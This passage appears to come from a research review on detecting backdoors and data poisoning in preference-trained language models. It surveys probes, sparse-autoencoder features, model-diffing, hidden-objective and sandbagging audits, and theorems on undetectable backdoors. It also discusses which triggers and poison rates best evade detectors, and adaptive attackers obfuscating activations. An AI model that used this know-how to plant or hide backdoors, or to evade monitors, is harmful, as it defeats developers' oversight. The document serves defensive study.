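Several features clearly affect backdoors that were not used to select them, but none controls every backdoor. The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal behaviour. The sentiment results are less informative than they look because there are only two labels, so any change that disrupts the classification could produce the attacker's label. Amplifying each of the five features produced that label at least 65% of the time in the fine-tuned model. Transfer to the weight-edited backdoor was weaker, and suppression reduced its success by at most 42%.

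Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise triggered prompts using only the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers, then applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. The table gives its average AUROC. The published averages include the backdoor used for training, so the third column gives the average without it. The last two columns give results for simpler detectors that use raw activations.

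| Model | SAE classifier, published | SAE classifier, new backdoors only | Difference of averages | Defection probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.784 | 0.76 | 0.651 | 0.636 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.677 | 0.67 | 0.466 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.662 | 0.68 | 0.672 | 0.672 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.740 | 0.72 | 0.650 | 0.566 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.807 | 0.79 | 0.629 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.56 | 0.493 | 0.396 |

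These figures are somewhat generous because they use the better of two classifier types for each model. They also exclude the weight-edited backdoor, on which the AUROC was 0.523, barely better than guessing. The best single feature reached averages of 0.697 to 0.868, but a defender would need triggered examples to identify it.

The classifier detects something that different backdoors share, but not reliably enough to monitor a chat service. If the scores of clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, a classifier with an AUROC of 0.784 would catch about 11% of triggered prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. On the PPO policies, WeightWatch caught nearly all triggered prompts at a lower false positive rate.

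The five shared features failed on a backdoor with a narrower subject. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it then favoured Israel in unrelated answers about that year. The five features did not respond strongly, and suppressing them did not stop the behaviour. Only two features controlled it consistently, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Preference poisoning that promotes a company may resemble this case more than it resembles a jailbreak, so features from jailbreaks could miss it even if the training method made no difference.

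A smaller test found no backdoor features. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors. One team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a question-answering model backdoored with the trigger word "playfully". The features active on neutral words, such as years and city names, changed when the text contained the trigger, but they changed in much the same way when it contained the harmless word "talkative". The team tested only one poisoned model and suggests that training the autoencoder with some knowledge of the backdoor might work better.

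Shared features might also help a developer prevent backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues blocked the five features during fine-tuning, the success rate of the harmful-answer backdoor in Qwen3 8B fell from 95% to 3%. They did not try this with preference training, which is often meant to strengthen a model's normal safety mechanisms. Blocking features could interfere with that, since backdoors that cause refusals were harder to block, probably because they overlap with those mechanisms.

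### Probes for sleeper agents and for known triggers

The defection probe in the table comes from Anthropic's work on sleeper agents, models that behave well until they see a sign that they are in real use. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that a probe built without any examples of the trigger could predict when such a model would misbehave. They computed the probe as the difference between the model's average activations for opposite answers to general questions, such as whether it is doing something dangerous.

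This approach assumes that the model represents its planted behaviour as a departure from how it should behave. A policy trained on poisoned feedback may not, because its training rewarded the harmful answer as the better one whenever the trigger was present.

Later results suggest that the probe's performance depends heavily on the backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues rebuilt the probe with 50 yes-or-no questions, including "Are you waiting for a trigger?" On Qwen3 8B, its AUROC was 0.835 for the backdoor that unlocked harmful answers but 0.444 for the one that produced a fixed phrase. The new questions may explain some of the difference from the Anthropic results. Similar probes that Zhong and Raghunathan built for a PPO policy also underperformed.

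Probes do much better when the defender has triggered examples. A TrojAI team trained a probe for each backdoor in 40 language models, using the difference between the average activations of triggered and clean prompts. The AUROC in the best layer averaged 0.935, with a median of 0.993. Most probes reached nearly their full accuracy by the fourth of 32 layers. Adding the last word of the trigger to the clean prompts did not lower the best results, so the probes were not just recognising that word.

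Accuracy depended mainly on where the attacker's text appeared in training. When it came directly after the trigger, the best AUROC averaged 0.998, compared with 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. Poisoning 2% of the data instead of 1% made almost no difference. The triggers in the five PPO policies are at the end of the prompt, directly before the answer, which may make them easier to detect than triggers in the middle of a long conversation.

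### Detectors that expect a fixed output

Some of the best published results depend on each trigger producing a fixed text, which is often not the case in preference poisoning. Triggers in the first TrojAI round on large language models worked this way, and the models had learned them so thoroughly that, given the word "mercury", they would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer".

BAIT, a scanner that a Purdue University team developed for the programme, searches for the attacker's text instead of the trigger. It adds a possible first token of that text to many ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues them all with the same words. It tries every token in the vocabulary, so it can find a planted sentence without knowing the trigger. BAIT uses output probabilities rather than activations. Its AUROC was 1.00 in the TrojAI round and averaged 0.98 on a wider set of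 125 models.

In Rando and Tramèr's attack, by contrast, the harmful answer depends on the question, so there is no fixed text for BAIT to find. A policy that praises a certain company might repeat a few words, but the rest of the answer would vary. Reese and colleagues also describe later models that answer correctly and then advertise an invented product, often in wording absent from the training data. This kind of backdoor is closer to the planted mentions in preference attacks, and BAIT's perfect score does not show that BAIT would find it.

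Detectors for text classifiers make a similar assumption, because the attacker chooses one label for all triggered inputs. Hu, Ding and colleagues, in *DUP*, combine two measures of how unusual an input's activations are. One is the Mahalanobis distance from clean data. The other describes how the activations change from layer to layer:

$$S=\frac{s_1}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Here the $s_j$ are the singular values of a matrix whose rows are the layer-to-layer changes, with $s_1$ the largest. A high value means most of the changes lie along one direction. Across three datasets, four attacks and four models, the combined detector had a recall of 93.7% at a false positive rate of 5.9%.

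These tests used a poison rate of 20%, and the detector measures distance only in the three layers that separate the classes best. A chat policy has no classes, so a defender would need another way to choose layers. Even among classifiers, the results did not always carry over to newer models. For film reviews with a rare word as the trigger, the combined detector caught every triggered review in BERT, a small model from 2018, but only 68% in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. An older method that counts unusual neurons caught 99.7% in BERT but only 17% in the Llama model, at a false positive rate of about 5% in both.

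### Comparing a model with an imitation

Haselhorst and colleagues assume less about how the attacker planted the backdoor. They train an imitation of the suspect model to match its activations in every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely activate the backdoor, so the imitation should not learn it. This should apply equally well to backdoors planted through preference training, if the behaviour has a narrow trigger.

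The same method has been used on both kinds of model, so the results are more useful for judging transfer. The table shows how much each suspect model differed from its imitation on each type of prompt, measured in standard deviations above the difference on ordinary prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but should not activate the backdoor.

| Trigger | Training method | Triggered prompts | Near misses |
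|---|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | Supervised | 40.4 | 3.0 |
| Openly racist prompt | Supervised | 9.2 | 0.7 |
| Severe emotional distress | Supervised | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| Government employee asking about policy | Supervised | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| SpyL4bb | PPO | 28.0 | 7.3 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | PPO | 34.4 | 5.6 |

The PPO policies fall well within the range of the others, so preference training does not by itself hide a backdoor from this method. But the comparison is not a fair test of the training methods, because the trigger was in about 25% of the PPO policies' training prompts, compared with about 5% for the other four models, and a fixed string may be easier to recognise than a subject or an emotional state.

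The high ranking scores reported earlier for the PPO policies also warrant some caution. Haselhorst and colleagues compared these policies with a separately trained chat model from the same Llama 2 family, and two such models would treat harmful requests differently even without a backdoor. The researchers argue that the differences were too concentrated on harmful requests to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal way to distinguish the backdoor's effects from that variation.

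Critics expect the method to have high recall but low precision, because many unusual prompts could produce large differences. Its developers agree, but reply that a flagged prompt can point to the trigger even if it does not activate the backdoor. In the Harry Potter model, ordinary questions about the books scored 6 standard deviations above normal on a measure based on cosine similarity, while prompts with the trigger scored 204.

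That reply is convincing if an investigator reads the top of the list, but less so if an alarm flags groups automatically. An alarm that flagged the highest-scoring 5% of the 518 groups of test prompts would flag about 26 even in a clean model. An investigator could repeat the procedure with a second imitation trained on different prompts and keep only the groups that score highly both times. This would still not reveal an arbitrary string such as "SpyL4bb", because no related subjects would lead the investigator to it.

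### Weak backdoors and unfamiliar training methods

If preference training does produce weaker backdoors, results on strong ones will overstate how well detectors work. TrojAI tested this by running its detectors on models the organisers had left out because their triggers did not work reliably enough. In the language-model round, each of four teams' best detectors had a perfect AUROC on the official models, but on 12 models with weaker backdoors their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, AUROC typically fell by less than 0.05.

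Haselhorst and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in one model. Within a few dozen steps of training their Harry Potter backdoor, related prompts began to stand out, even though the backdoor was still activating on many of the wrong prompts. So an unreliable backdoor can still leave a trace, though this one came from supervised fine-tuning.

A TrojAI team at Indiana University also analysed in theory what makes a backdoor detectable. They measured the distance $d$ between the model's normal task and the backdoor task, defined as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of inputs and outputs. Let $s$ be the share of triggered inputs in the backdoor task, $n$ their share in normal use, and $\Delta$ the amount by which the backdoor changes the outputs for them, from 0 to 1. If triggered inputs are more common in the backdoor task than in normal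 use, the team's result can be written as

$$s-(1-\Delta)\,n\;\le\;d\;\le\;s$$

For a string that never appears in normal use, $n$ is 0 and the distance is $s$. If the backdoor task has the same mix of inputs as the training data, the distance is 0.25 for the five PPO policies but only 0.05 at the lowest poison rate that reliably worked with one pass of PPO. If the trigger is a common phrase, a small change in the outputs can reduce the distance further. For example, if $s$ is 0.05, $n$ is 0.04 and $\Delta$ is 0.1, the distance could be as low as 0.014. The theory does not show how far the activations would move, but it suggests that rare poison with an ordinary trigger and a modest effect would be the hardest to detect.

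The programme's broader results are another reason for caution. Many detectors worked well on new architectures and datasets but were extremely sensitive to settings such as the learning rate and the number of training passes. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with DPO or PPO is a larger change than adjusting either setting. Reese and colleagues list RLHF among the training stages the programme had little opportunity to study.

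No published study appears to compare the internal changes that supervised fine-tuning, DPO and PPO make when used to plant the same backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through another form of reinforcement learning. Their method's top-ranked group of prompts, out of 518, was the one that reveals how a task will be graded. But nearly all of that training concerned graded tasks, so the ranking might reflect the subject of the training rather than the cheating.

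A direct comparison would be feasible because Rando and colleagues released their poisoned datasets and the five policies. Researchers could use the same data and triggers to train matching models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then run each detector on all three versions. They would need to choose models in which the trigger works about equally often, because a difference in detection might otherwise reflect only the strength of the backdoor.

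## Can inspection find poisoning that has no trigger?

Poisoned feedback can also change a policy's answers to all users. In the most successful attacks by Baumgärtner and colleagues, the policy praised a chosen company or group in nearly every answer, without any trigger. Other attackers might want longer answers or fewer refusals. Ordinary testing can reveal such a shift only if testers measure the right property, and there are too many properties to measure them all. Internal inspection would help if it could suggest which properties to test.

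### What a defender can compare

Many backdoor detectors compare triggered inputs with clean ones. If the planted behaviour appears on every input, both groups contain it, and subtracting their activations cancels it out. Looking for unusual activations fails for a similar reason. WeightWatch, for example, takes its normal ranges from the policy's own conversations, which would already include the planted behaviour.

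A defender can instead compare the model with an earlier version of itself. Suppose that honest training changes the average activations by $b$, that the poison adds a further change $s$ on a share $q$ of inputs, and that the two effects simply add up. The average difference between the two versions is then

$$\bar\delta=b+q\,s$$

If a trigger appears in one prompt in 10,000, $q$ is 0.0001 and the poison almost vanishes from the average. A shift that affects every answer has $q = 1$, so the whole of $s$ remains. But $s$ is hard to tell from $b$, because preference training on unpoisoned data also changes the model's behaviour everywhere.

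The other option is to examine the training data, either for a trait the defender already suspects or for any consistent difference between preferred and rejected answers.

### The hidden-objectives audit and its successors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of whether investigators can work out what a model has learned. The researchers taught a model a list of 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it also exploited others that the training had not rewarded. Its hidden objective was to produce whatever reward models supposedly score highly.

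The researchers made up the biases and planted this objective themselves, and no attacker poisoned any annotations. The model also learned about the biases from documents describing them, and an annotator who only labels answers could not supply such documents.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine its weights and training data, and they all found the objective. The fourth could only send it prompts, and did not find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) describes SAEs as one of several techniques used in the audit and reports that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result does not show whether they could have found the objective from activations alone.

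Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a repeatable version of such audits, *AuditBench*. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and then not to admit it. They used different combinations of training methods to produce 56 models. An automated investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour.

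With ordinary conversation alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The most useful tool had a second language model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Tools that read or changed activations were less useful. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only supervised training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The same tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points on models that had instead learned not to confess through KTO, a preference-training method that uses separate good and bad examples.

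SAEs gave little benefit overall, but they clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The investigator discovered this in one of 16 runs without the SAE and in eight with it, because features related to AI governance led it to the subject. Two prompting tools did better, with 15 successes each. In another model, which cheated on programming tasks, the SAE showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the cheating.

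Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour through supervised training and used KTO only to prevent confessions, so their benchmark does not test preference poisoning either. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar contest with ten models, some of which deliberately did badly on tests. SAEs showed promise there, but the researchers tried them only after the contest, when they already knew the answers.

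### Comparing a model before and after training

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested the comparison between model versions directly. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, has three steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts, and average the difference between their activations in a middle layer.
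2. Translate this average difference into the words it most resembles.
3. Add a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever it has learned.

An automated investigator then used the results to guess the subject of the training. Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, it identified the broad subject in 91% of cases after asking at most five questions. An investigator without the activation differences was right in 39% of cases, even with 50 questions. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on number sequences, much like the German-speaking model of Clarke and colleagues. The words "cat" and "kitty" were among those most similar to its activation differences, although neither appeared in the training data.

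None of the 33 models learned its behaviour through preference training, and each was trained on data about a single narrow subject. Broad training of the kind that produces chat models left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the narrow data, the investigator no longer reliably identified the subject. Even at a 5% poison rate, a preference dataset is more diluted than that mixture, with 19 ordinary pairs for every poisoned one.

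Szablewski and colleagues tested models trained with DPO. They gave two models, each with about a billion parameters, one of three harmless quirks: a preference for Italian food, a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions, or a belief in false facts about baking. In the most realistic version, they worked the quirk into OLMo 2's original preference data and repeated the DPO stage. They also adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, whichever method had planted it.

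One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. An automated investigator using it identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on average across the training methods, but in only 10.8% when the quirk came from the realistic DPO stage. Those DPO models were also among the hardest to interpret when the researchers exaggerated the activation differences, as in the third step above. SAEs gave little usable signal for any training method.

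This is the closest published test to trigger-free preference poisoning, and it suggests that results from supervised fine-tuning are too optimistic. It differs in that the quirks appeared only in certain contexts, such as conversations about food, and the researchers rewrote or added pairs instead of flipping labels. It is also unclear why the results were poor. Dilution alone does not explain them, because mixing unrelated data into the training data for the other methods made quirks harder to read in some models and easier in others.

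A defender can make a similar comparison without looking inside either model. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the scores that the two versions give to each possible next token $v$ after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{after}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v$ is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The method finds the tokens that appear most often among those with the largest score increases. On models with planted reward-model biases like those in the 2025 audit, it found words related to about a third of the biases in a single pass over ordinary text. When Kocher and colleagues diluted the training data, the method found more relevant words than the Activation Difference Lens at every ratio they tried.

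Like WeightWatch, all these comparisons require the earlier version of the model.

### Scoring the data for a known trait

A defender who suspects a particular trait can look for it in the data before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a character trait, such as flattery:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{with trait}}-\bar h_{\text{without trait}}$$

One average comes from answers that show the trait, and the other from answers that don't. Lambert explains that software can produce the vector from just a plain-language description of the trait.

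A preference pair can be scored by $(h_w-h_l)\cdot v$, which is positive if the label favours the trait. Averaging this score over a dataset can hide rare poison. If 1% of pairs score 3 and the rest average zero, the dataset's average is 0.03. Ranking the pairs by score might still put the poisoned ones near the top, unless many honest pairs also differ strongly in that trait.

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues used such directions to flag data that would change a model's character, but they tested supervised fine-tuning, not preference training. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested a related method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), also without preference training. They averaged the activations that a dataset produces in a model not yet trained on it, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations, and asked the model about its favourite animal, leader or place.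 The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target that each dataset secretly promoted.

| Target | Before training | After training | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |

The method predicted the direction of change for three of the four targets but got New York City wrong, and it greatly underestimated the effect for Reagan. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The researchers tried several multiples and reported the best result, but a defender could not know before training which multiple would work best. Every item in these datasets came from a biased source, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the method would detect a small amount of poison in an otherwise clean dataset.

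Preference training does feature in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, in which Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) planted traits without a trigger in Llama 3.1 8B. The traits included overconfidence, formality and a habit of mentioning goblins. For each trait, they altered 5% of the supervised data and replaced the answers to 5% of the DPO prompts with new pairs that favoured it. They then computed a direction for the trait and used it to correct the reward during DPO:

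$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. Because the correction already accounts for the trait, the policy gains less by expressing it. The correction substantially reduced the planted traits, so a direction in the activations can limit the damage from poisoned preference data. But the researchers knew which trait to remove, and they did not test whether the direction could identify the poisoned pairs.

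### Describing a preference dataset in words

A developer who has no particular trait in mind needs a list of what the labels reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) produce one in *What's In My Human Feedback?*:

1. Convert both answers in each pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
2. Train an SAE with 32 features on these differences, so that about four features are active for each pair.
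3. Have a language model describe each feature by comparing pairs in which it is strongly active.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

The embeddings come from a general-purpose text model, so this method doesn't use the internals of the reward model or the policy. Across seven datasets, the features captured 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance at predicting which answer people preferred.

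The most relevant result concerns LMArena, a website where users vote on chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, often because users chose an alternative with toxic content. Movva and colleagues flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy on a set of safety comparisons rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and its other abilities did not suffer. They did not train a policy with it.

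The method found a preference that weakens refusals, although no one had specified that preference in advance. But the preference was widespread, since refusals played a part in 16% of pairs. If four of 32 features are active in each pair, the average feature is active in an eighth of the dataset. The pairs that Baumgärtner and colleagues added made up only 1% of the Reddit data, so they might not get a feature of their own. More features might help, but Movva and colleagues found that larger SAEs gave more redundant and less interpretable results. The method could also miss a planted preference for long answers. A feature for long answers can appear, but the last step holds length constant, which could hide much of that feature's effect on which answer wins. A developer could find this preference more simply by counting words.

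Bhalla and colleagues applied SAEs to the activations of the model they were training to predict how DPO would change it, then checked the predictions against the finished policy. They grouped related features and measured which groups were more active in the preferred answers of Dolci, a public preference dataset. These differences explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group changed after DPO. For narrower predictions about how the model would respond to a particular kind of prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of these kinds of prompt made up only about 0.1% of the data.

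The search found that some Dolci pairs reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the policy refused fewer harmful requests after DPO. Other pairs reward agreement with users' speculative theories about physics. Developers can therefore use SAE features to predict which broad preferences a policy will learn from its feedback.

### Was the preference intended?

Neither Movva and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues attribute these unsafe preferences to an attacker. The LMArena votes came from ordinary users who apparently wanted their requests fulfilled. Someone trying to weaken a model's refusals could have cast the same votes.

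Suppose that two datasets contain identical pairs and labels, one from sincere annotators and the other from saboteurs. If a developer trains a model on each with the same settings and random numbers, the two models will have the same weights and produce the same activations, so nobody can determine which one an attacker influenced by inspecting only the models. Inspection can show that a model learned a preference, but not what the people who supplied the data intended.

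A preference that looks hostile can have an innocent explanation. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning, which makes a campaign against environmentalism a less likely explanation. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. A model trained on these pairs could still learn to avoid sustainability where it is relevant, and an attacker who wanted that result could submit pairs that look just like these.

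Asking the model is also inconclusive. In a baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), an open copy of the hidden-objective model never admitted to exploiting reward models. In *Did you lie?* (2026), the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has no planted objective, made the opposite error. It gave false confessions on four of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

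Audits with planted behaviours avoid this problem because the researchers know what they planted and can check each guess against it. A developer who inspects a real model has no such record and will find many preferences that nobody intended. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help investigators find planted behaviours help as much with natural ones.

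Evidence of intent has to come from records of where the data originated. Inspection can help by linking a preference to particular pairs, which the developer can then trace to their suppliers. If one supplier provided 10% of a dataset but 90% of the pairs that favour a certain company, the developer would have good reason to investigate. The supplier might still have an innocent explanation, such as having given its annotators different instructions. Honest annotators can also differ consistently from the majority. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators in the Community Alignment dataset prefer paragraphs to lists, although most prefer lists.

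A developer can correct an unwanted preference without knowing who caused it, as Movva and colleagues did by flipping labels. Many developers would accept overruling users whose votes reward toxic content. The choice is harder when the preference is for a favourable tone towards a company or a political position, because the correction could remove either an attacker's influence or the sincere opinion of most annotators.

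## Does detection hold against an attacker who expects it?

Rando and Tramèr designed their attack to change how a model behaves, not to escape inspection. WeightWatch's recall on policies built this way therefore applies to an attacker who is not trying to evade detection. An adaptive attacker, who knows about or expects the defence and plans for it, may be harder to catch.

Let $A$ be the set of attacks that an attacker could carry out and that would achieve the attacker's goal, and let $R(a)$ be a detector's recall on attack $a$. The adaptive attacker picks the attack with the lowest recall, so for any attack $a_0$ in this set that researchers happen to test,

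$$\min_{a\in A}R(a)\;\le\;R(a_0)$$

A published detection rate is an upper estimate when attackers know the detector, because they can choose a trigger it rarely catches. For example, the activation-difference baseline caught 55% of triggered prompts on average across the five PPO policies, but only 12% on the policy with the trigger "SpyL4bb", which an attacker choosing among those five triggers would have picked.

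The US standards institute NIST (2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks that many defences are backed by experiments rather than guarantees and may fail against new attacks. How far recall could fall depends on the size of $A$, which in turn depends on the attacker's access.

### Three levels of access

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Role in preference poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator who only labels | Which of two given answers wins | The narrowest form of the attack |
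| Supplier who writes data | Prompts, answers and labels | Usual for attacks with a trigger |
| Someone who controls training | The data, the training code, its random numbers and the final weights | Only if the developer uses a compromised training platform or downloads a finished model |

The malicious annotator whom Rando and Tramèr describe also writes prompts, so that attack needs the second level of access.

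An annotator who knows exactly how a detector works still cannot measure the activations of a model that the developer has not yet trained. An attacker who controls training can check whether a backdoor escapes detection before handing over the model.

Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) report in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* that attacks can evade activation-based detectors in image classifiers. In language models, their attacks evaded several backdoor detectors at once when the attacker controlled training, but only partly when the attacker could just poison the data. The poisoned data consisted of example answers, so applying the data-poisoning result to preference pairs is an inference.

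### A game between attacker and defender

Experiments cannot cover every possible attack, but theorems sometimes can. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game in which the attacker knows the detection method. It concerns functions that answer yes or no, such as whether a model complies with a request:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
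2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from $D$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs:

$$f^*(x^*)\neq f(x^*),\qquad P_{x\sim D}\big(f^*(x)\neq f(x)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each half the time, and must say which. The defender can see the function's full description.

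The trigger has to be chosen at random in the second step. An attacker who chose it could take any two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original, so the defender could do no better than guess. Real attackers choose their triggers, which makes the game's positive results less reassuring.

#### What the defender can detect

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the best achievable chance of winning is

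$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big)$$

Here $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension $d$ measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and takes their majority vote. Small samples seldom include an input on which the backdoor acts, so the vote usually matches the original function. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function on the given input, the defender raises an alarm.

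The proof limits the defender's error to about $15d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the VC dimension and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of inputs on which the backdoor acts. The Alignment Research Center, where the work was done, says in its summary, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the proof would then guarantee an error below 1% only if the backdoor acted on fewer than about one input in ten trillion. Learning often works better in practice than such bounds suggest, but the method in the proof is far too slow to run.

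With realistic computing power, whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends on the class of functions the model belongs to. Christiano and colleagues prove that if defenders can efficiently learn a class of functions from examples, they can also efficiently detect backdoors in it. The researchers prove that detection is also efficient for decision trees of moderate size, if all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, and the defender only has to check whether the input leads to an unusually long series. This is a simple form of internal inspection, because it examines how the function reached its answer.

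A cruder kind of inspection, which searches for rare patterns at individual gates, can fail even on a simple logical formula. Christiano and colleagues give an example with a backdoor on a single input. When the formula's inputs are random, every gate receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so the search would find nothing. A search for unusual activations fails in much the same way when latent separability does not hold. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, so detection can depend on how the defender represents the computation.

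Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the functions used in the proof.

### Backdoors that no test can find

The game lets the defender examine a particular input, as WeightWatch does when someone uses a policy. A developer who wants to approve a model before release has a harder task. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) conclude that whoever trains a classifier can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, again under cryptographic assumptions. For some simple kinds of network, this holds even if the defender has the weights and the training data. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep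 Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the conclusion to a large class of deep networks. The weights of these networks are distributed almost identically with and without the backdoor, so more computing power would not help the defender tell them apart.

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) prove in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, provided that the correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure.

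### What the theorems imply for annotators

In all these negative results, the attacker chooses the function, the weights or the random numbers used in training. An annotator chooses none of these, so the results do not show that an annotator can plant an undetectable backdoor. The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors suggests that data poisoning would probably be detectable, citing spectral signatures. This is weak support for detecting poisoned preference data, because spectral tests on such data failed against attackers who did not try to hide.

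The game also leaves out the developer's knowledge of how the model was trained, which ARC suggests could make detection feasible even in the worst case. A developer who buys labels but runs the training has a complete record of that training, unlike someone who downloads the finished policy.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a positive result for backdoors that enter training only through labels. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if an input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Training on the poisoned labels is itself a way of learning $V$ from examples. A defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore repeat the training and get a model $h$ that recognises the trigger about as well as the attacker's model does:

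$$P\big(h(x)\neq V(x)\big)\;\le\;\varepsilon_1P\big(V(x)=1\big)+\varepsilon_0P\big(V(x)=0\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon_1$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor fails, and $\varepsilon_0$ is the share of other inputs on which it activates when it should not. If these are 10% and 2%, and half the inputs contain the trigger, the defender's model is wrong on at most 6% of inputs. An attacker who works only through labels therefore cannot plant a reliable rule that nobody else could learn. Kaneko extends the theorem to poisoned preference pairs by treating the pipeline from pairs to reward model to policy as one training procedure.

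Kaneko tested the theory on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker's models distinguished triggered inputs from others with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule was chosen to be hard to learn, both were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing.

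A developer who suspects nothing gains little from this theorem, because it assumes that the defender already has inputs correctly labelled as triggered or untriggered. Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. In one experiment, an existing search tool supplied good enough examples for all but the most complex rules. However, the search used the attacker's fixed response, which a defender would not normally know. The theorem also assumes that the poisoned training inputs resemble the triggered inputs used later, which may not be true of everything a supplier writes. Because the proof works by repeating the training, it is not evidence that activations would reveal the backdoor.

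### A fair test

A fair test would first set limits on the attacker's access, the share of pairs they may poison, their computing power, and their knowledge of the detector. The attacker would then act, and the defender would refit the detector to the finished model, as Bailey and colleagues did. If the detector stayed fixed, the attacker might defeat only an outdated version of it.

Tests should use several kinds of triggers that the defender has not seen. Bailey and colleagues warn that testing only simple triggers can give a false sense of security. Results should include the worst case as well as the average, since an attacker would aim for the worst case.

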